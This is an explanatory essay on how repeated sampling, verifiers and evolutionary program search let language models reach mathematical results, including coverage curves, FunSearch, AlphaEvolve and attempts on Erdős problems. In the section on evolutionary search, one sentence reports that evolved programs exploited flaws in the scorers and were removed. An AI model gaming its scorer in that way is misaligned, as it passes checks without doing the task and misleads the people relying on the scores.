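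The gains also depended heavily on having an answer key to identify correct samples. On MATH, the coverage of the smaller Llama model rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Majority voting and a model trained to score answers could not reliably recognise the rare correct samples, so the largest gain over the same range from using either to pick an answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The software tests gave inconsistent results on the same solution for 11.3% of the issues, although leaving those issues out changed the overall results very little.

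The experiment is good evidence that many samples can make up for a weaker model. But all the problems had known solutions, so it doesn't test whether many samples can take a model past the best human result.

### Why the average success rate misleads

Brown and colleagues found that once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved usually shrinks roughly as a power of n, such as 1/n or 1/√n. This is odd, because under the coverage formula the chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially, which is far faster.

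Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained it using the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems. Each problem on its own followed the exponential formula. The slower curve appeared only in the average, because success rates varied widely between problems.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^n is 1/(n + 1), so 9 samples leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, ten samples would leave about 0.1% unsolved. With evenly spread rates, it takes about a hundred times as many because, after the first few samples, nearly all the unsolved problems have very low success rates.

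Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average unsolved share follows a power law, shrinking like 1/n^b with n attempts, exactly when the density of success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. An even spread of success rates gives b = 1. When b is smaller, more problems have success rates near zero, and coverage climbs more slowly.

A model's average success rate can therefore be a poor guide to its coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of the smaller Llama model, whose success rate on MATH problems averages 27%. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. The measured success rates on individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

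Bay and Yearick prove that putting the average success rate into the coverage formula gives an upper bound, and that the true coverage is lower whenever some problems are harder than others. As n grows, coverage approaches 1 minus the share of problems whose success rate is exactly zero.

The same pattern appears in a more recent model. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the software issues in the SWE-bench Verified collection with one attempt each, and that at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. If all the issues had been equally hard, eight attempts would have missed only about one in 7,000. Faulty tests may account for some of the remaining 21%, but probably not most.

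Coverage at large n is difficult to predict from a small experiment. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that coverage on some sets of problems may not follow a power law. Even when it does, the first few hundred samples can follow a steeper curve than later ones, so a line fitted to the early data extrapolates badly. Their method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the number of successes on each problem. It predicted the true results of 10,000 samples per problem more accurately than earlier methods did. But it assumes that every success rate is above zero, so it predicts that coverage eventually reaches 100%. This excludes the possibility that matters most for unsolved problems, which is that the model's success rate on them is zero.

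Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) suggests that the share of problems a model solves at least once can level off well below 100%, even with many more runs. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are difficult to guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the 290 problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that further runs would level off below 50%. It then picked ten problems that no model had solved in any of its runs. GPT-5 tried each of them 100 more times and solved none.

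That last test can't distinguish a very small success rate from zero, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If each of the ten problems had a success rate of one in 1,024, there would still be a 38% chance that all thousand extra attempts failed, even though about 3,000 attempts at each problem would probably solve it. The estimate also applies only to GPT-5 as it was in 2025, since a better model would have different success rates on the same problems.

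### What a checker can do without a good prior

Guessing an encryption key is an extreme case in which premise 3 fails completely. A common kind of encryption uses a 128-bit key, a random string of 128 zeros and ones. A computer can easily check a guess by trying it on an encrypted message whose contents are already known. But there are 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one.

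A language model would do no better, because nothing people have written makes one random key more likely than another. A model that has learned from lists of leaked passwords can do better on passwords that people choose themselves. It can try common words and birthdays first, and may find a weak password in a few thousand guesses. The verifier is equally good in both cases, but the model's prior carries information about the answer only in the second.

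Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) state the key-guessing point as a theorem in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. If a generator produces random strings of D bits and the verifier sees only complete strings, finding one particular string takes 2^D attempts on average. A verifier that could judge incomplete strings would greatly reduce that number, but a well-designed cipher gives no hint that half of a key is right. The paper also constructs tasks where a fast verifier exists and the generator gives every string a probability above zero, but finding a valid string is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Premises 1 and 2 hold for those tasks, and unless P equals NP, no fast method solves all of them.

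If computing time doesn't matter, however, a checker is enough on its own. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method, now called Levin search or universal search, that needs a fast checker but no other knowledge of the problem. It runs every possible computer program in turn, giving each one a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length, and checks whatever the programs output. If a program of length L bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin search finds the solution in roughly 2^L × t steps, including the time for checking, even if nobody knows which program it is.

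The factor 2^L doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant. But for a program of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, that constant is 2^1000, or about 10^301. Levin search could in principle find the best packing program for the hexagons, or a short formal proof that no mathematician has found, but nobody could ever run it for long enough.

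A language model can replace the blind preference for short programs. If the model writes a suitable program with probability p, sampling finds one after about 1/p attempts. For a 1,000-bit program, raising p from 2^−1000 to one in a million makes an infeasible search feasible, at a cost of perhaps a few thousand dollars. Levin search would eventually find such a program too, so the model's human-like prior doesn't expand what can be found in principle, but it can reduce the computation needed by a factor with hundreds of digits.

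### Why a prior learned from people might reach past them

One reason a model trained on human work might give useful probability to results no human has achieved is that it learned from many people. Suppose solving a problem takes a technique from one field and a fact from another, and that one mathematician in a thousand knows the technique and one in a thousand knows the fact. If these are independent, one in a million knows both, and that person may never have looked at the problem. A model trained on the literature of both fields may have learned both. If it uses each in 1% of its samples, again independently, one sample in 10,000 contains both, and 30,000 samples would probably include at least one that does.

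The weak point of that calculation is its assumption of independence. People rarely write about the two subjects together, so a model writing like an expert in one may become less likely to bring in the other. Epoch AI's results are some indirect evidence that unusual knowledge matters. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved, and it was the only model that could search the web. But at least some of the knowledge it used probably came from the search and not from its training.

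Another reason is that attempts vary, and a model can make far more of them than a person can. For example, a model with a one-in-four chance of getting each step right completes the ten-step proof in about one attempt in a million. Epoch AI calculates that if the model gets each step right half the time, 709 attempts give it an even chance of at least one success. Doubling the chance at each step makes each attempt about a thousand times more likely to succeed, so improving the model can help more than any affordable increase in samples.

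Repeated sampling is very unlikely to find a solution that needs something the model almost never writes. If one of ten steps is an idea that the model produces once in a billion attempts, being good at the other nine hardly helps. Suppose a page of relativity is 400 tokens long. If Silver and Sutton's model, trained on the physics of 300 years ago, gave each token an average probability of 95%, it would produce that page about once in 800 million samples. At an average of 90%, it would do so once in 2 × 10^18. Many different pages could explain the same idea, which improves the odds, but the sentences that break with Newton would have much lower probabilities than the rest. Nobody knows whether the combined probability of all those pages would be high enough for sampling to find one.

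Training can also make rare solutions rarer. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to find a path through a branching graph, using examples that showed the correct path but not how to choose it. The models got steadily better at solving the problem in one attempt, but their coverage over many attempts rose and then fell, because they became confident in one branch at each fork even when it was wrong. When the researchers reversed the examples so the models no longer had to guess at the fork, coverage stayed near 100%.

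A second experiment used models trained on school mathematics, with half the solutions written in words and half as code. Coverage fell much less when each problem appeared in both forms than when each appeared in only one. The models were small and the tasks simple, so the effect may be weaker in the largest systems, but it is still a good reason not to choose a generator only by how often its first answer is right.

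A related problem is that larger models can repeat themselves. *HypoSpace* (2025) tested leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, by asking for many different explanations of the same observations. On some of the larger tasks, the models kept giving valid explanations but increasingly repeated earlier ones. A thousand samples from such a model could contain far fewer than a thousand different ideas.

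Attempts can also fail at different steps. Checking only finished answers then wastes much of what they get right, since a correct step in one attempt can't fix the same step in another. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, which the mathematician wrote with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, reports eleven independent attempts by a language model at a seven-step problem. Together the attempts covered most of the solution, but only one reached the right answer. One success in eleven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%, so it is weak evidence of how many samples such problems need.

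## Search guided by checks on partial solutions

Search applies the verifier to partial solutions, so the generator can keep its correct steps when a later one fails. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right one time in ten. If the verifier can check only the finished solution, the generator needs about ten billion (10^10) attempts to get every step right at once. If the verifier can check each step as it appears, the generator can retry each step until it passes, which takes about ten tries per step and about 100 for the whole solution.

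Similarly, a combination lock with ten dials has ten billion codes, but if each dial clicked at the right digit, a thief could open it after trying at most 100 positions.

Botta and colleagues show that with feedback on every bit, finding a particular string of D bits takes about 2D guesses. An attacker who got such feedback could therefore find a 128-bit encryption key in about 256 guesses.

### What the shortcut assumes

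The figure of 100 depends on the verifier judging each step separately, immediately and without mistakes. It also depends on every correct partial solution having a correct next step that the generator can find.

A verifier can't always judge a step alone. An early choice of data format, for example, may look fine until the finished program has to handle a million records. In a solution with ten steps and ten options per step, a verifier that can judge only pairs of steps reduces the search to about 100 tries for each of the five pairs, or 500 in total. If it can judge only five steps at a time, each half takes about 100,000 tries, or 200,000 in total. Checking only finished solutions could take ten billion tries, so even occasional feedback greatly shortens the search.

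Checks on partial solutions help much less when many of the steps that pass lead to dead ends. In sudoku, a computer can instantly reject a grid with two 5s in one row, but a partly filled grid with no repeats may still have no solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, one proposed step in ten passes the check, and half of the steps that pass lead towards a solution. One run in 1,024 would then take the right step all ten times, so the search would need about 1,000 runs of 100 tries each, or 100,000 tries. If only one passing step in ten led towards a solution, it would need about a trillion tries.

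To avoid dead ends, Botta and colleagues define an ideal verifier that accepts a partial string exactly when some way of finishing it is correct. But a fast verifier of this kind could be used to solve the problem quickly, by testing each possible next symbol and keeping one that passes, so a problem with no fast solution has no such verifier. Practical systems therefore have to estimate whether a partial solution is promising, and the estimates can be wrong.

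### Tree search with a value estimate

Partial solutions form a tree that starts from an empty solution, with a branch for each possible next step. A search program usually decides which branch to extend using a value estimate, a prediction of how likely a partial solution is to end in success.

Monte Carlo tree search is a common method. The program follows the most promising branches to a partial solution it hasn't extended yet, adds a next step, estimates the value of the result, and updates the average value of every branch on the path. It also adds a bonus to branches it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't keep following only those that looked best early on. One standard rule scores a branch as v + c√(ln N / n), where v is its average value, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of tries across all the branches at that point, and c sets the size of the bonus.

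For example, with c = 1 and 100 tries split between two branches, a branch with an average value of 0.6 after 90 tries scores 0.83. A branch with an average of 0.4 after 10 tries scores 1.08, so the program tries the second branch next. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined this kind of search with one neural network that proposed moves and another that estimated who would win.

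Language models often use a simpler method called beam search. The program keeps, say, five partial solutions, has the model propose five next steps for each, and keeps the best five of the resulting 25. This uses a fixed amount of computation per step, but a partial solution that ranks sixth is permanently discarded.

### Step-level verifiers

A step-level verifier, or process reward model, estimates whether the latest step is correct given the steps before it. This differs from a value estimate because a model that restates the problem or lists its conditions has written nothing false but may be no closer to an answer.

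Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compared the two kinds of score. The generator was a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the step-level verifier was a separate model with 7 billion. To train a value estimate, the researchers sampled ten continuations of each partial solution and used the share that reached the right answer as the target. They tested several methods on five sets of questions covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

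| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated per problem (on MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 samples | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote of 25 samples, weighted by step scores | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search on step scores | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search on value estimates | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Guided sampling on both scores, then a vote | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search guided by step scores used about 34 times as many tokens as a single sample and was less accurate on average. It raised accuracy from 70.6% to 77.4% on MATH, which is close to the problems the verifier was trained on, but lowered accuracy on science, common-sense and logic questions, partly because the verifier was less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Widening the beam eventually lowered accuracy on science questions and olympiad problems.

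The best method in the table uses the scores less strictly. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with a probability that rises with both scores. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently and takes a vote, so one bad judgment is less likely to ruin all of them.

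The token counts leave out the computation needed to run the verifier. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that guided sampling took about 290 trillion arithmetic operations per problem, while the majority vote took about 45 trillion. Increasing the number of votes from 5 to 25 had raised accuracy by about three percentage points, so using the extra computation for more samples might have closed some of the gap.

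### Going back after a rejected step

A generator can also delete some of its text when the verifier rejects it. In the algorithm of Botta and colleagues, the verifier checks the text after every token. If the text is rejected, the program deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the ones the model gives the highest probability, and continues sampling. It can do this only a fixed number of times.

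They first tried this on a small model trained to write balanced brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. They collected prompts on which the model had made mistakes. Starting one token before the mistake, the model finished correctly 33% of the time. This rose to 37% when the program first deleted one token, and to 79% when it deleted eight. Deleting more tokens helped because the text leading up to the mistake was usually unlike anything in the model's training data. A simple verifier, trained on fewer than 800 examples, raised accuracy to 92% when the program could go back up to four times and delete six tokens each time.

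The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, in which CodeLlama, a Meta model for writing code, wrote tests for a simple Python function. The score was the share of requested tests that were both correct and different from the others. Ordinary sampling with well-chosen settings scored 66.0%, and backtracking with the trained verifier scored 71.4%. Backtracking with a verifier that gave random scores reached only 66.3%, so the improvement probably came from the trained verifier's judgments and not from the rewriting alone.

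A verifier can also identify faults in a solution. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) had a model list the possible faults in each of several finished candidates. If no candidate looked good enough, the model repaired the top two and wrote a third solution from scratch, and the verifier then chose again. Unlike selection alone, this can succeed when every original candidate is wrong.

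The method scored higher than selection alone in nine of 16 tests, the same in four and lower in three. The largest gain was four percentage points, on a set of hard science questions. The method also generated more candidates than selection alone, so the results don't show that repair is a better use of computation than more sampling.

### FunSearch

Evolutionary search repeats this kind of rewriting thousands of times or more. It scores whole programs instead of single steps, but each program is a starting point for the next, so a good program that falls short of the goal still helps.

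*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used this method to improve on the best known results for an open mathematical problem, finding the largest cap set. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line. In eight dimensions, the points are the 3^8, or 6,561, lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, where the largest cap set has 20 cards.

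The best known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points. Checking a proposed set of 512 is easy. For any two points, exactly one third point completes a line, so a computer checks that this point is not in the set for each of the 130,816 pairs. Finding such a set is much harder, because there are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points (*X-evolve*, 2025).

In FunSearch, the language model had to write only the function that gave each point its priority. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, which went through the points in order of priority and added each one unless it completed a line. Every set the program built was therefore a valid cap set, and its size was the score. The first version of the function gave all points the same priority.

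The system then ran this loop:

1. It picked two earlier functions, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first.
2. Codey, a Google model for writing code, wrote a third version.
3. The system ran the new program and discarded it if it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid result.
4. It stored the other programs with their scores, so that later prompts could use them.

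The researchers didn't train Codey on the problem. They chose a fast model over a better but slower one and drew on the order of a million samples. In four of 140 runs, or one in 35, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points.

The researchers also used FunSearch on a related quantity, the cap set capacity, which measures how quickly the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that it is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. One program FunSearch found raised the lower bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read its code, they noticed that it treated groups of three positions symmetrically. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. X-evolve later raised it to 2.2203.

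FunSearch is good evidence that rewriting and scoring programs can surpass the best human results, even with a model that was weak by later standards. It is weaker evidence for unaided search, because people supplied the framework for the program and the largest improvement in the capacity bound came after they had noticed the symmetry.

### Scores that show progress

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast scorer, a framework with one part left to write, and a score that measures improvement. They say theorem proving falls outside this scope because it is unclear how to score a failed proof in enough detail. A proof checker can confirm that each step is valid, but it can't measure how much of the proof remains.

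Suppose beating a record takes ten improvements, and the model finds the next one in one rewrite out of a hundred. If each improvement raises the score, the search keeps it and needs about 1,000 rewrites in total. If the scorer reports only whether a program has beaten the record, the first nine improvements don't change the score, so the search has no basis for keeping them. The chance of finding all ten in one attempt is one in 10^20.

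People can sometimes turn a pass/fail test into a more detailed score. For a problem with 1,000 conditions, they can count how many a candidate solution meets, and for software they can count the tests passed. This helps only if a higher count means the candidate is closer to a full solution. A program that returns its input unchanged passes every sorting test whose input is already in order, but no small edit will make it sort.

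### Local optima and lost diversity

A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck. Suppose the best program so far packs hexagons in straight rows, and the model has adjusted the spacing until no small change helps. A tilted arrangement might be better, but its first rough version would probably score worse than the adjusted rows, so the search would discard it. Researchers call the adjusted rows a local optimum because every nearby solution is worse, even if a better one exists further away.

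FunSearch reduces this risk by running several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it deletes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one from the best program on a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs by their scores on the test inputs, so that many programs with identical results don't crowd out the rest. It chooses a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a setting that falls as the island fills up. With T at 10, a group that scores 500 is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a program as one that scores 490. With T at 5, it is about 7.4 times as likely. Lowering T therefore makes faster use of the best programs but reduces variety.

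Another defence is to restart the search. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rewrites for each system and task. They then worked out how best to divide a fixed number of rewrites between more runs and longer runs, and the answer depended on the system. With about 800 rewrites on one scheduling task, the best division was four runs of 196 for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve.

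The number of runs also changed which system ranked first. One task was a Heilbronn problem, which asks how to arrange points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve had the best average result from a single run, but EvoX had the best result from forty. Many papers report only one to three runs, so their rankings are not very reliable.

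### Search against plain sampling

The ten-step calculation suggests that search should beat plain sampling by an enormous margin, but the margin has usually been small in recent experiments with evolutionary search.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. They spent $20 per method on each problem. One simple method drew independent programs and kept the best. The other generated programs in rounds and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high scores. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The comparison is rough because the cost limited them to one ShinkaEvolve run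 per problem.

How people set up the problem could matter more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower numbers are better, every method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times larger that came from the researchers' change rather than from the search.

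Comparing methods by number of attempts can also make evolutionary search look better than it is, because each rewrite uses tokens on a prompt containing earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that a rewrite used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. They gave both methods the same number of tokens, so sampling got about six times as many attempts, and they removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scorers. Evolutionary search then led by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons, was slightly behind in one, and led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

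Correcting for the sixfold difference in token use reduced the average advantage of evolutionary search across the 15 comparisons only from 9% to 7%. Extra samples used few tokens but added little, and the last doubling of their number improved the best result by between 0% and 3.6%. Evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might have favoured it more.

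*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, a 2026 study of programs that divide up the capacity of mobile networks, also found that independent prompting gained little after the first few of 64 attempts, while evolutionary search kept improving. The study matched the two methods on number of attempts but not on tokens, so the comparison probably favours evolutionary search.

Plain sampling may do so well partly because a single sample already contains some search. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that developers can either wrap a model in a search program or train it to search within one long answer. In the token comparison, the model spent between a quarter and a half of each independent sample reasoning before it answered.

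A small advantage can still decide whether a system beats the best human result. One of the nine problems in the $20 comparison is to pack 26 circles into a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human packing had a sum of about 2.634. Independent sampling reached 2.632, sampling in rounds reached 2.6359 and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.6360. The three results differ by less than 0.2%, but only the two methods that built on earlier programs beat the human record.

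## Checked results that went past the best human ones

The new packings of circles and hexagons improved on the best human ones by half a percent or less. How significant that is depends on how hard people had already worked on these problems.

### Which human result to beat

A model can beat a typical expert, the best individual, or everything that people have found together. A model that solves every exercise in a graduate textbook beats most mathematicians, but people have already solved those exercises. Beating the best individual is easier than beating the whole profession, because nobody has read more than a small part of the literature. Only a result beyond everything people have found shows that a model has gone past the work it learned from.

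That baseline is also the hardest to measure, because nobody has a complete list of what people know. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of the many hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, explained that he lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

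### People also guess and check

The generation-verification gap helps people too. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention". People try things without knowing which will work, keep what passes a test, and build on it. Mathematicians discard many false starts for every proof, and referees then reject some of the proofs. If Campbell is right, the best human results already come from centuries of generating and checking, so the gap alone gives a machine no advantage.

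In a simple model, people have made H attempts at a problem, a machine makes M attempts of the same quality, and all the attempts are independent. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the machine's chance of beating the best human attempt is M/(M + H). If people have made 1,000 attempts, the machine needs 1,000 for an even chance and 9,000 for a 90% chance. If people have made only ten, it needs 90 for a 90% chance.

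There are three replies to Campbell's objection. Each machine attempt takes few resources, so M can be much larger than H. A model has read more widely than any person, so its attempts can combine techniques that no single person knows. And many of the problems have had few people working on them, so H is often small. This last reply makes the success less impressive, because the machine had few human attempts to beat.

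H is also hard to count. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem may consider and reject thousands of ideas without writing them down, so one human attempt could be equivalent to many samples.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and reported trying it on more than 50 math problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

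AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method still works when each entry is itself a 2×2 matrix, so it handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method is a list of 2,304 coefficients, and a computer can check it almost instantly by multiplying everything out and comparing 4,096 totals with the correct ones.

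The human record was 49 only among methods that don't assume a × b equals b × a. Shmuel Winograd published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970, but both methods make that assumption. It is generally false for matrices, so their methods can't be applied to larger matrices block by block, as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't make the assumption. For extremely large matrices, theorists already had methods that need far fewer multiplications in principle, but those methods are impractical.

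In the follow-up study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

Rediscovering a record is weak evidence that a system can surpass people, because the record may have been in the language model's training data. Even a good method can only match a record that can't be improved. Improving a record is much stronger evidence, because there was no better answer to copy. Both studies also reported their failures, but their success rates don't carry over to mathematics in general, because the researchers mostly chose problems that suit the system, in which the aim is to construct an object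 that scores well on a numerical measure.

Most of the gain here seems to come from selection and from how people set up the problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that can run on freely downloadable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. This suggests that the choice of generator probably matters less than the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that human experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

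AlphaEvolve is therefore fairly good evidence for the first reply to Campbell, that low-effort attempts can beat human records. It is weaker evidence that models produce ideas people lack, since general-purpose optimisation software did as well on the hexagon-packing problems.

### Proofs, and the failures nobody counted

Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, and so have no generation-verification gap in the usual sense. Solving them doesn't mean finding an object with a good score.

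In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, from 1939, is that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be reversed. Anyone can check a counterexample by computing one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

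For other problems, the object to check can be a formal proof. A test based on formal proofs also lets a model prove that a conjecture is false, while a program searching for an object that doesn't exist will search forever. But writing the formal proof can be a huge job. An OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in the plane, in an 18-page argument. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

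In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results, from an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it had also spent $2,000 on each of 490 failures, each success would have cost about $100,000 with the failures included.

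In a lecture that year, Tao said that such announcements tend to leave out the failures, the cost, the guidance that people gave, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

Scientific American reports that the main step in at least one of Astra's results combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". This supports the second reply to Campbell, because both ideas had been public for seven years and nobody had combined them in that way.

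Models already in use may have been able to solve some open problems if someone had asked them to. One of the ten results was that non-sofic groups exist, which means that finite arrangements cannot approximate every infinite group. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved this in ordinary chat sessions. However, the answer was public by then, and knowing that a statement is true saves a model from trying to disprove it.

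### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

Epoch AI then ran a test that counts failures. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five comparable problems before then.

Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no help from people. It could use Lean, standard mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A separate program compiled the proof in isolation, confirmed that it proved exactly the required statement, and rejected any proof that relied on extra assumptions.

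GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved Problem 1, but Epoch AI didn't count it because the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

Epoch AI afterwards gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it solved five problems in all:

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
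|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, no two subsets have the same sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n positive whole numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best human construction had got the fraction down to about 22%. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes, so the conjecture is false.

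The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. That is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and Bloom included only problems whose solutions would. But Astra failed on the great majority of the problems. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems without solving any, so its average success rate on them is probably below 2%.

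Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so selection among samples can't explain those results. The other four models failed all eight of their attempts at the two problems. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, eight straight failures would happen only once in 256 times, so Astra was very probably better at generating solutions. Repetition did help on the other three problems, where only four of ten attempts succeeded.

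A single attempt also includes a lot of checking, because the model can write part of a proof, run Lean, read the error messages and revise, for up to 72 hours. This is closer to searching with a verifier than to drawing one sample from a human-like prior. Astra is also not purely an imitator of human text, and some of its strength as a generator may come from training on checked outputs (premise 4).

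Astra could not have copied these answers, because none of the 68 problems had a known proof in August 2026. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. They add that the proofs may turn out to be new arrangements of known ideas, and that experts will need time to decide.

The results count against the view that AI succeeds only where few people have tried, because most of the 68 problems had received a great deal of attention over the past few decades. Bloom had criticised earlier claims because many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

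The number of solved problems kept rising after the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks anyone's solutions, with or without AI, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results, by a model it had not named or released. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%, though it could be higher because OpenAI may have left out successes it found less interesting.

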